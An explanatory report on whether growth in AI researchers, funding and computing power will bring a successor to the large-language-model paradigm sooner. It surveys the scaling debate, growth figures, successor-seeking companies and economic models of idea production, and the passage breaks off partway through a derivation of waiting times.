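# Do more researchers, money and computing power bring the next AI paradigm sooner?

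## What is a successor paradigm, and why might its arrival depend on research effort?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing to produce text, computer code and chains of reasoning. They are based on a few ideas, most of which a much smaller research community found before 2020. That community now has far more people, money and computing power. Some researchers think that machines with general, human-like intelligence will need another idea as important as those, a successor to the language model. If they are right, it matters whether the extra resources bring that idea sooner.

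AI has changed its basic approach before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the history of language modelling into three periods. At first, researchers wrote rules of grammar and meaning by hand, which worked only on small problems because someone had to list every exception. Between 1980 and 1990, the field turned to statistics and used large collections of text to estimate how likely words are to occur together. After about 2010, it turned to neural networks and has stayed with them since.

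### How today's models learn

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The weights, also called parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them. The architecture determines which units feed which others and what operations happen in what order. People choose it before training begins, and the choice affects what the network learns easily and how well the work spreads over many chips. Today's language models mostly use an architecture called the Transformer, whose central operation is attention. For each word in a passage, the network calculates how relevant each earlier word is and takes more information from the more relevant ones. During training it can do this for all the words at once, which suits chips that perform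 many calculations in parallel.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network receives human text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the network has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters that could perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

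Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The problem often has an answer that a computer can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the stages after pretraining have started to match or overtake it in computing power used. After training ends, a released model can spend longer on a hard question, look things up and run other programs, but its weights do not change in response to what happens while people use it.

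### What would count as a successor

A successor paradigm is a new architecture or learning method that would replace this recipe as the main route to more capable AI. The recipe also improves steadily without being replaced. For one standard image-recognition task, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year since 2012, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most such gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. At that rate, the requirement falls almost 60,000-fold in ten years. Steady improvement can therefore produce very large gains, so a successor is distinguished more by its new architecture or learning method than by the size of its gains.

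Genewein and colleagues count a topic as an evolution of the present paradigm if a large community is already working on it with the biggest models. Their examples include much longer memory, better decisions in changing environments, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures, such as networks that imitate the electrical spikes of brain cells, or pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They think such shifts will probably come when progress within the present paradigm plateaus.

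This line is blurry. It depends partly on how many people work on a topic, so an idea could cross it just by becoming popular. It also counts some outright rivals of the Transformer's attention mechanism as evolution. A more practical test is how much of the recipe survives. The recipe would have a successor if most developers gave up next-token prediction for some other way of learning. Swapping attention for an operation that needs less compute would only improve the recipe, as long as developers still trained models to predict human text and then applied reinforcement learning.

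### The idea, its recognition and its scaling up

A paradigm can be said to arrive when someone has the idea, when the field recognises that the idea beats what it already uses, or when companies build it at full scale. These events can be years apart. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual list of recent breakthroughs: the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and large language models from about 2020.

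Neural networks were an old idea by 2012. Lu and colleagues note that they had spent decades as a minority programme that most of the field had written off, so recognition came long after invention. With the Transformer, the delay was shorter and lay in discovering its other uses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recalls that its inventors wanted to beat the best translation systems. The same architecture also turned out to be very good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. The language model of 2020 kept the 2017 architecture, so 2020 marks a scaling up more than a new idea.

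Research effort is the total amount of researchers, experimental compute and AI labour that goes into finding new ideas. (Experimental compute is computing power used to test ideas, rather than to train or run released models.) Research effort affects these events in different ways. Having more people at work makes it more likely that somebody has the idea. Recognition also requires enough computing power to test the idea at a convincing scale, and colleagues willing to look at the result. Scaling up depends mostly on money and chips. The focus here is mainly on the idea and its recognition.

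In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) passes on an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented the Transformer two years before it appeared in 2017. Before 2017, many researchers had seen that attention would let them spread training over more chips and carry information across longer passages. The argument has the benefit of hindsight, since nobody has counted the other combinations of ideas that looked equally promising in 2015 and led nowhere. It also implies a limit on how much time extra effort could have saved. If the ingredients became available in 2015, more people looking for the right combination could have saved at most two years. To save more, researchers would have had to develop the ingredients sooner too.

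### The dispute over whether a successor is needed

The target in this dispute is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as a human. Language models largely drafted this report from the research organisation RAND, and people checked it.

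People who expect the present recipe to be enough point first to its record. Sarma and colleagues summarise their case, which is that models' errors have fallen predictably as developers added data and computing power, that this has held over several orders of magnitude, and that there is no reason in principle for it to stop at any particular size. Scale has also brought new abilities. Patel recounts that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and have found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In a public debate reported by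 the news site The Decoder, Adam Brown argued that scaling up current models can keep producing more capable ones. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, because AI research, like mathematics, is full of problems whose solutions a computer can check. If he is right, the present recipe might produce its own successor.

The best-known opponent is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs," he said in January, according to Fortune (2026). Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, summarises his reason: language models do not reliably grasp physical laws or predict what an action will lead to, which he thinks planning depends on. LeCun makes an exception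 for mathematics and software. In October, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that in other fields, LeCun thinks today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) stresses that a language model needs vast amounts of text, while a person can learn from a few examples and apply the lesson somewhere new. Even Patel grants that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, cannot do his video editor's job. The most pessimistic version, which Sarma and colleagues describe without endorsing, is that current models can neither reach AGI nor invent whatever would.

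The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because much of the dispute is about what counts as new. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI. But they class the missing pieces they list, such as continual learning, as evolutions, and a believer in scaling could accept every one of them. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether the next and much larger models handle tasks unlike anything in their training, since both camps expect scores on existing tests to keep rising. The effect of research effort on the date of a successor does not depend on which camp is right, because a better method can arrive even if the old one would have been good enough.

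### Two intuitions about effort

One intuition is that more research effort must help. Nobody knows in advance which idea will work, so progress comes from trying many, and a field with more people and machines tries more of them each year. The standard economic theory of innovation makes the same assumption. In the version by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, as Lu and colleagues summarise it, advances arrive at random, at a rate that depends on research spending. AI now has more researchers, money and computing power than ever before, so on this view the next breakthrough should come sooner.

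The opposite intuition comes from how research fields behave as they grow. When two teams test the same idea in the same month, they do twice the work to learn one thing. Easier discoveries tend to be made first, so later researchers face harder problems and have more to learn before they can work on them. Researchers also gather around approaches that have already succeeded. Lu and colleagues point out that ten thousand researchers who converge on one paradigm are not exploring ten thousand directions.

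Repetition makes each additional researcher less useful, but a larger field still explores at least as many ideas as a smaller one. Crowding can reduce the search for a successor even as the field grows, because a successful approach could draw in people who would otherwise have worked on its rivals. When problems get harder, more effort can bring a successor sooner than less effort would have, without making the wait shorter than it was for earlier breakthroughs. A field with ten times the effort, facing a problem that needs ten times the work, waits about as long as it did last time, but would have waited far longer without the extra effort.

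Economists express the strength of such effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. Suppose a field makes one major discovery every ten years on average, and its research effort grows fourfold. If the elasticity of the discovery rate is 1, the rate also grows fourfold, and the average wait drops to two and a half years. If the elasticity is 0.5, the rate grows by the square root of four, so it doubles and the wait drops to five years. If the elasticity is zero, the wait stays at ten years. A negative elasticity, which severe crowding could in principle produce, would make the wait longer.

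When effort grows by a factor *m*, the discovery rate grows by *m* raised to the power of the elasticity. Going from 100 researchers to 400 therefore shortens the wait by the same fraction as going from 100,000 to 400,000, so halving the wait requires adding far more people in a large field than in a small one.

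## How much larger is the research effort, and how much of it seeks a successor?

Estimates of how fast the research effort has grown vary widely with the measure used. Papers submitted to the field's best-known conference have risen about fifteenfold since 2012. The computing power that OpenAI rents rose about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. How much sooner a successor should come depends on which of these matters more for new ideas, and on how much of the effort goes to anything other than improving language models.

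*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected the existing estimates in September. By those estimates, the number of staff at the leading laboratories had been doubling or tripling each year, and the world's stock of AI chips had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The table compares some newer figures for both with figures for 2012, when AlexNet appeared, and 2017, the year of the Transformer. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

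| Measure | About 2012 | 2017 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | about 1,500 | about 3,200 | 21,575 (2025) |
| Papers accepted by NeurIPS | about 370 | about 680 | 5,290 (2025) |
| Staff at Anthropic | did not exist | did not exist | about 5,300 (September 2026) |
| OpenAI's yearly spending on computing | did not exist | about $8 million | about $50 billion (planned for 2026) |
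| World stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | no comparable count | no comparable count | about 20 million sold by the end of 2025 |

The latest conference figures come from a forum post, *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025). The Anthropic headcount comes from the company's filing to go public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's budget for 2026 and the estimate of the chip stock come from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

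### Papers

NeurIPS, a yearly machine learning conference, had 90 papers at its first meeting in 1987 and 140 in 1994, according to Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics. Submissions grew by about 17% a year between 2012 and 2017, and by about 27% a year between 2017 and 2025.

Some of that growth came from authors who would once have sent their work elsewhere. Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications worldwide in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, only a 2.4-fold increase. The community that produces AI papers has therefore grown somewhere between a few-fold and fifteenfold since 2012, or at most about four doublings.

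Paper counts are also a poor measure of how many new ideas researchers produce. Many papers report a small variation on a known method, and authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it is counted again. Language models have also made papers easier to write. This year, 123 submissions to the NeurIPS track for position papers, 12.7% of the total, risked rejection without review unless their authors showed substantial human engagement. But paper counts also miss most of what the largest laboratories learn, because they now keep many of their methods secret.

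### Staff

Laboratories have grown much faster than the field around them. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, or about 2.7 times a year, which is within the range that Cunningham and colleagues give. The Information reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year, while OpenAI went from 375 to 770. Anthropic's headcount has therefore tripled every year, on average, for almost four years, which is a surprisingly long time to sustain that rate.

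These employees include salespeople, lawyers and the engineers who keep the service running for customers, as well as researchers. The non-research groups have probably grown fastest as revenue has risen. Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent staff, which leaves out part-time contractors who prepare data. The counts are also hard to compare between companies. For Google, Epoch AI counts only the main AI division, so Google's total may leave out the kinds of support workers that OpenAI's includes.

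More important for the date of a discovery, a laboratory can grow without the field growing. When a researcher leaves a university for Anthropic, the total number of AI researchers stays the same, though the move may speed up that researcher's work because the company has far more chips. The staff of two or three companies could therefore triple while the number of people working on AI grows by a quarter a year.

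Headcount also leaves out AI labour, the third part of research effort. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power these agents use.

### Chips

The growth rate of 3.3 times a year for chips is already out of date. It comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, and that period includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the boom, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Its overview page, *AI chips*, dates this finding to October 2026 and gives a similar figure, 2.6 times, for the latest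 year's growth in total capacity. At that pace, capacity would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100 equivalents by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Actual performance can be lower because chips also have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Most of the estimates could be off by about half in either direction. They also count chips on delivery, and installation takes months, so Epoch AI puts the number running at the end of 2025 at 12 to 16 million.

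Epoch AI's series starts in 2022, so the table has no stock for 2012 or 2017. The hardware used for the breakthroughs of those years gives some idea of how much computing power has grown. In 2012, a team trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games. A single H100 performs several hundred times as many operations a second as both cards together, though on less precise numbers. In 2017, another team trained the larger version of the Transformer in three and a half days on eight data-centre chips. A student could now rent more computing power than either team used.

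Most of today's AI chips are not used for research. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Other companies use the rest for tasks such as recommending videos and running freely available models. The five developers also need some of their computing power to serve customers. According to an estimate that Longterm Wiki summarises, OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing bill in 2024 on research and development, and the rest on running released models. Much of the research spending went on experiments rather than final training runs.

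The two largest independent laboratories' share of that total has been growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Some of this growth is only chips moving from one laboratory to another, as people do when they are hired. Anthropic has agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one.

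AI companies' computing power can't grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. In a simple case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple what they have every year, while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that could grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. The industry's spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

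### Money

Spending has risen faster than any count of people. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and Epoch AI puts the figure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are on course to invest $770 billion this year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but most of the equipment they are buying will serve customers, so that sum is a bad guide to research.

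Even the spending that does go to research has grown faster than the research effort, because prices have risen. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were almost six times those of a year earlier. If its staff grew about 2.7-fold over that year, the cost per employee more than doubled. Most of the increase came from shares given to employees, which tend to cost more as a company's value rises, even if employees do no more work. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic attributed much of the fall in its profit margin to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

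Cunningham and colleagues remove this inflation with a simple rule. The growth of research effort equals the growth of spending minus the growth of prices. Equivalently, it is the average growth of the inputs, with each input weighted by its share of spending:

growth of effort = (share of staff × growth of staff) + (share of computing × growth of computing)

Growth rates here are continuous, meaning they are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff, given a weight of one third, and computing both grow 2.5-fold a year, effort also grows 2.5-fold. If computing instead grows fourfold, as OpenAI's did, effort grows about 3.4-fold. A leading laboratory's effort has therefore probably been growing about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, before counting any AI labour.

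The same calculation is much less certain for the whole field since 2012. Researchers spent most of their money on people then and spend most of it on chips now, so no fixed pair of weights fits the entire period, and the result depends on the weights chosen. Measured by the number of people, the field's effort has doubled about four times at most. OpenAI's spending on computing has doubled more than twelve times since 2017 alone, but this overstates the change for the field, because OpenAI was a small newcomer in 2017 and Google already had far more chips. We should expect a modest speed-up from this growth if new paradigms come from people having ideas, and a much larger one if they come from experiments.

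### Companies that say they want a successor

Almost all of this effort goes into improving the current approach or selling products based on it. A few companies have raised money with the stated aim of replacing it, but their methods differ enough to make the group hard to count.

Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is the clearest case of an effort to build a successor. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun wants to train models on video and other records of the physical world instead of training them to predict the next token. The network would turn a scene into a compact internal description and predict how that description changes, rather than predict every pixel. This would let it ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. A system could then plan by using these predictions to test possible actions. Such a method would be a successor because it changes both what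 the network learns from and what it learns to do.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, left to start Ineffable Intelligence and set out early in 2026 to raise about $1 billion. Silver wants systems that learn from their own experience by reinforcement learning, without first training on human text. Genewein and colleagues would call that a paradigm shift, so this company also counts as seeking a successor.

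Safe Superintelligence has raised more than either of them. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had around 20 employees. The company has said little about its method, but Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the years of progress by scaling were giving way to a new period of research, and that today's models generalise much worse than people do. His remarks suggest that the company is looking for a different way of learning, though investors have to take that on trust, and the money may still fund something close to current methods.

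Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, worked there for seven years and helped to develop its first reasoning models. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that Tworek once believed large-scale reinforcement learning was the last piece language models were missing, but now thinks it has not led to AGI. Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is seeking an architecture that keeps learning while people use it. According to 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, Tworek calls the Transformer the bottleneck to faster progress and thinks a new laboratory would be bound to lose if it trained Transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

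Tworek also has an explanation for why nobody has replaced the Transformer in almost ten years. Code for a new architecture used to be hard to write. If a small test worked, the researcher still had to get approval for much more computing power and gather a team to scale it up, and many ideas were dropped at that stage. Coding agents now make that code easy to write. Tworek reckons that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make research 30 times faster. That estimate covers only writing and running experiments, but researchers would still need approval for a large run, and a small company has fewer chips to give them.

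Whether Core Automation seeks a successor depends on how "successor" is defined. Genewein and colleagues class learning after release as only an evolution, but Tworek wants to achieve it with a new architecture, which could be a successor.

Pathway, a much smaller company that raised about $10 million in its first major funding round, has published an architecture called Dragon Hatchling. The network has many simple units that affect only their neighbours, and it stores short-term memories by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, roughly as brains are thought to do. In 2025 Pathway's researchers reported that models with up to a billion parameters matched Transformers of the same size on language and translation. The models still learn by predicting text, so a widespread switch to them would improve the current approach more than replace it.

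World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, has raised over $1.2 billion to build models that generate and understand three-dimensional spaces. People often group it with AMI Labs because both companies talk about "world models". But World Labs' published aim is a new ability and a new kind of training data, and it could pursue both with familiar networks, so it belongs only in a generous count of efforts to find a successor.

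Some of the best-funded new laboratories belong in neither. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has started Discovery Loop with other former senior Google employees. It raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a page that collects news reports. Its investors are funding its stated aim of speeding up science with AI, though it could invent a new architecture along the way, as any AI laboratory could. Reflection AI, which has grown to about 320 employees according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, builds large models that others can download. It competes with the leading laboratories using much the same methods.

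On a strict count, Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence account for about $5 billion, including the sum that Silver set out to raise. World Labs would bring the total to a little over $6 billion. The companies raised this money over about two years and will spend it over several more. If the $5 billion lasts three years, that is about $1.7 billion a year.

### Public programmes and the large laboratories

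Public funding for a successor is small by comparison. SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, has offered about €125 million in a competition for European teams pursuing new approaches to frontier AI. The cloud companies are investing more than that every two hours this year. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £42 million into a programme to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold. The programme funds new hardware, which could help a successor by making some other architecture practical, but it doesn't fund research into new ways of learning.

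Ordinary research grants pay for much more exploratory work than these special programmes do. A professor who studies networks that imitate the brain's electrical spikes usually has a computer science or neuroscience grant that doesn't mention replacing language models, so the academic share is nearly impossible to add up from budgets.

The biggest unknown is how much of the large laboratories' effort seeks a successor. They certainly explore alternatives. In May 2025 Google showed a language model that starts with random noise and refines a whole block of text at once, whereas a normal model writes one token at a time. Later that year, Google researchers published an architecture in which different parts of the network learn at different speeds, so it can learn new facts while losing less of what it already knew. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that about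 half of its effort went to scaling and half to innovation. But innovation here includes every new idea, such as better training data and longer memory for present models, so the share that seeks a successor must be far smaller than half.

Tworek is more pessimistic about large companies. According to 许, Tworek thinks commercial pressure and the high cost of failure push them towards the safest route, more scaling. Tworek has just left one of these companies and has a competing one to promote, so this view is not impartial, but large companies do have an incentive to choose the safe route. OpenAI, for example, plans to spend $50 billion on computing this year and needs products that will pay for it.

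A rough calculation shows that this hidden part could matter even if it is a small share of the laboratories' research. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 and Anthropic is on course to spend about $29 billion, for a total of nearly $80 billion. The calculation assumes that half of this goes to research, a smaller share than OpenAI's in 2024 because both companies now have many more customers to serve. Each 1% of that research computing aimed at a successor would then be worth about $400 million a year, and 4% would match all the companies on the strict list combined. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would add more.

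No laboratory publishes the percentage of its research spending that goes to seeking a successor. If it is between 1% and 10%, successor-seeking research, including the new companies' work, makes up about 5% to 14% of the combined research spending of the new companies and these two laboratories. Counting every large developer would make the new companies a smaller part of the total, so the share would fall towards the percentage that large developers devote to alternatives. A reasonable guess for this broader share is a few percent, and 10% would be surprising.

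### A small share of a much larger field

A few percent of today's spending is a lot of money by 2012 standards. At the end of that year, the three people behind AlexNet auctioned their new company, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Safe Superintelligence has raised nearly seventy times as much. Training AlexNet took two graphics cards, and every company on the strict list can afford thousands of far better chips. The search for alternatives to the language model almost certainly has more money and computing power now than all neural-network research had when AlexNet appeared.

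The margin is narrower when measured in people. NeurIPS received about 7% as many submissions in 2012 as in 2025. If 7% of current work explores replacements for the present recipe, then as many people are looking for a successor today as worked on every kind of machine learning represented at the conference in 2012. But most of the 2012 papers did not concern neural networks. If a tenth of them did, the work on the idea that won would equal only 0.7% of 2025 submissions. The search for a successor could easily be that large even in a field devoted almost entirely to language models.

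We can't tell much from these comparisons about how many separate ideas people are trying. Three billion dollars buys an enormous amount of computing for each employee of a 20-person company, but all 20 may be testing the same idea. Sutskever told Patel in the same 2025 interview that AI now had more companies than ideas. The number of directions under serious study may therefore have grown much less than the money since 2012, and less than the number of researchers.

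## What do models of idea production say about the time to a discovery?

Economists were studying the link between research effort and discovery long before anyone trained a large language model, mostly to explain why rich countries keep getting richer. A standard formula for that link goes back to the Stanford economist Charles Jones and *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). With a few added assumptions, it also gives an estimate of how much sooner a discovery should come when more people look for it:

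growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A measures how far research has progressed. Jones uses it for the productivity of an economy, while in work on AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. The growth rate of A is its percentage increase per year. E is research effort. The constant θ (theta) converts units of effort into units of progress and is larger in fields where progress is easier.

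The duplication parameter, λ (lambda), measures how the growth rate changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 68%, because some of the added work repeats what others are doing. The difficulty parameter, β (beta), measures how past progress affects the growth rate. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled. If β is zero, past progress does not affect the growth rate.

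When effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate, where r = λ/β is the return to research. At that point, the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. If r is 2, each doubling of effort eventually brings two doublings of A. For AI software, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

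### Why constant effort stopped looking like enough

Before Jones, the leading model was Paul Romer's, published in 1990. In this notation, it sets β to zero and λ to 1, so a fixed number of researchers raises productivity by the same percentage every year, forever. Romer reasoned that today's engineers are more productive than earlier ones because they can use everything those engineers learned. According to *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models, Romer chose the exact form partly for mathematical convenience, and warned that only data could show whether research opportunities were running out.

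Jones pointed out that the data already contradicted Romer's model. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. Under that model, growth should have become about five times as fast, but it did not speed up at all. The essay also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who calculated that with 25 times as many researchers as in 1930, the American economy should now be growing by about 50% a year instead of 2%.

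Other economists tried to keep the assumption of constant returns by supposing that a larger population develops more kinds of product. The number of researchers per product then stays the same, and so does each product's rate of improvement. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, growth keeps accelerating, which is the problem these economists were trying to avoid. If it rises faster, the research on each product shrinks, and long-run growth again depends on how fast the population grows.

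These models are still useful for thinking about AI because they separate the total number of researchers from the number working on one problem. In an estimate of when a successor to the language model will arrive, E should be the effort that goes into finding one, which is probably a few percent of the field's total. That effort grows as fast as the field only if its share of the total stays the same.

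### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of whether β is above zero. It defines research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Romer's model predicts that this ratio stays constant. To include laboratories and equipment, the paper counts researchers as the number that total research spending could have hired at the average pay of highly educated workers.

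The clearest case from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the pace of doubling stayed about the same, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Their published article (2020) likewise finds that a doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

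The table gives this and some of their other cases, from the 2017 version. The last column assumes that λ is 1.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
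| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | not comparable |
| Sales of 469 US companies | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Cotton is the exception, and only when the count includes research on pesticides and herbicides. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Progress in a field can therefore get easier for a while before it gets harder, perhaps because early findings open up several new lines of work at once. Progress on a young approach to AI might follow the same pattern.

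Chips have one of the faster falls in research productivity but by far the smallest positive β. Their research productivity fell quickly because the industry increased its effort quickly and used up the easier improvements sooner. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology, so for chips it is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. Each doubling needs 2^0.2 times as much research as the one before, or about 15% more. For the whole US economy, β is 3.4, so each doubling of productivity needs more than ten times as much research as the one before.

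### Objections to the evidence

As soon as the working paper came out, the economist Brad DeLong (2017, *Should-Read*) accepted that ideas get harder to find if progress means percentage growth, but asked why progress should be measured that way. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Chips have become easier to improve if progress is measured in transistors added rather than percentage growth. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors per year as one in 1971. Absolute gains get easier if β is below 1 and harder if it is above 1. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) puts β for the US economy at about 3, so even absolute gains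 have become harder there.

Nobody knows whether to count a successor paradigm as a percentage improvement on what came before it or as one idea. The Transformer could be counted either way, so the evidence on percentage growth doesn't tell us whether each new paradigm takes more work than the last.

Critics have also questioned whose research to count and what caused the decline. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in chips fell 8-fold under their narrowest count of the industry's spending, and 347-fold when they counted only Intel. The blog Nintil takes the Intel result as a hint that some companies may be getting worse at research, rather than ideas getting harder to find. The post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also disputes that ideas are the cause. Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes: established companies spend more on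 defending their market position, and governments spend relatively less on basic research. A field could reverse these changes, but not a shortage of easy ideas.

The most important limitation for AI is that most of the case studies follow one technology as it improves. The next AI paradigm would be a new technology, more like the first transistor than the next doubling of chip density. Perhaps each line of research gets harder to advance, but new lines are no harder to start than before. Bloom and colleagues answer that the figures for the whole economy include new lines as well as old ones, and research productivity fell there too. They concede that all the added researchers may have gone into improving existing products, while the number looking for new ones stayed the same. They think this is unlikely in a growing population, but it seems more plausible in AI, where commercial pressure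 pushes most new money towards language models.

### From effort to waiting times

We can turn the formula into a date by assuming that a discovery becomes possible once A reaches a fixed level. This treats the discovery as requiring a known amount of work, although the timing of any single breakthrough depends partly on chance. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

If effort stays constant, solving the formula gives

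wait = (target^β − present^β) / (β × θ × E^λ)

where "target" and "present" are the two levels of A. Effort appears only in E^λ, so the wait is proportional to E^(−λ). Tenfold effort makes it 10 times shorter if λ is 1, 5.6 times shorter if λ is 0.75, and 2.5 times shorter if λ is 0.4. A wait of 30 years would fall to 3, 5.3 or 12 years.

β affects the length of the wait but not the fraction by which extra effort shortens it. A very hard problem might take 300 years instead of 30, but if λ is 0.75, ten times the effort would still make the wait 5.6 times shorter. DeLong's objection doesn't affect this result either, because the target is the same whichever units we use.

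Research effort in AI is growing, so the later years of a wait contribute more work than the earlier ones. Let T0 be how long the discovery would take at today's effort, and let g be the continuous growth rate of effort. Each year's useful work is proportional to E^λ, so it grows at the rate λg. After T years, the total equals (e^(λgT) − 1)/(λg) years of work at today's rate. Setting this equal to T0 and solving for T gives

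T = ln(1 + λ × g × T0) / (λ × g)

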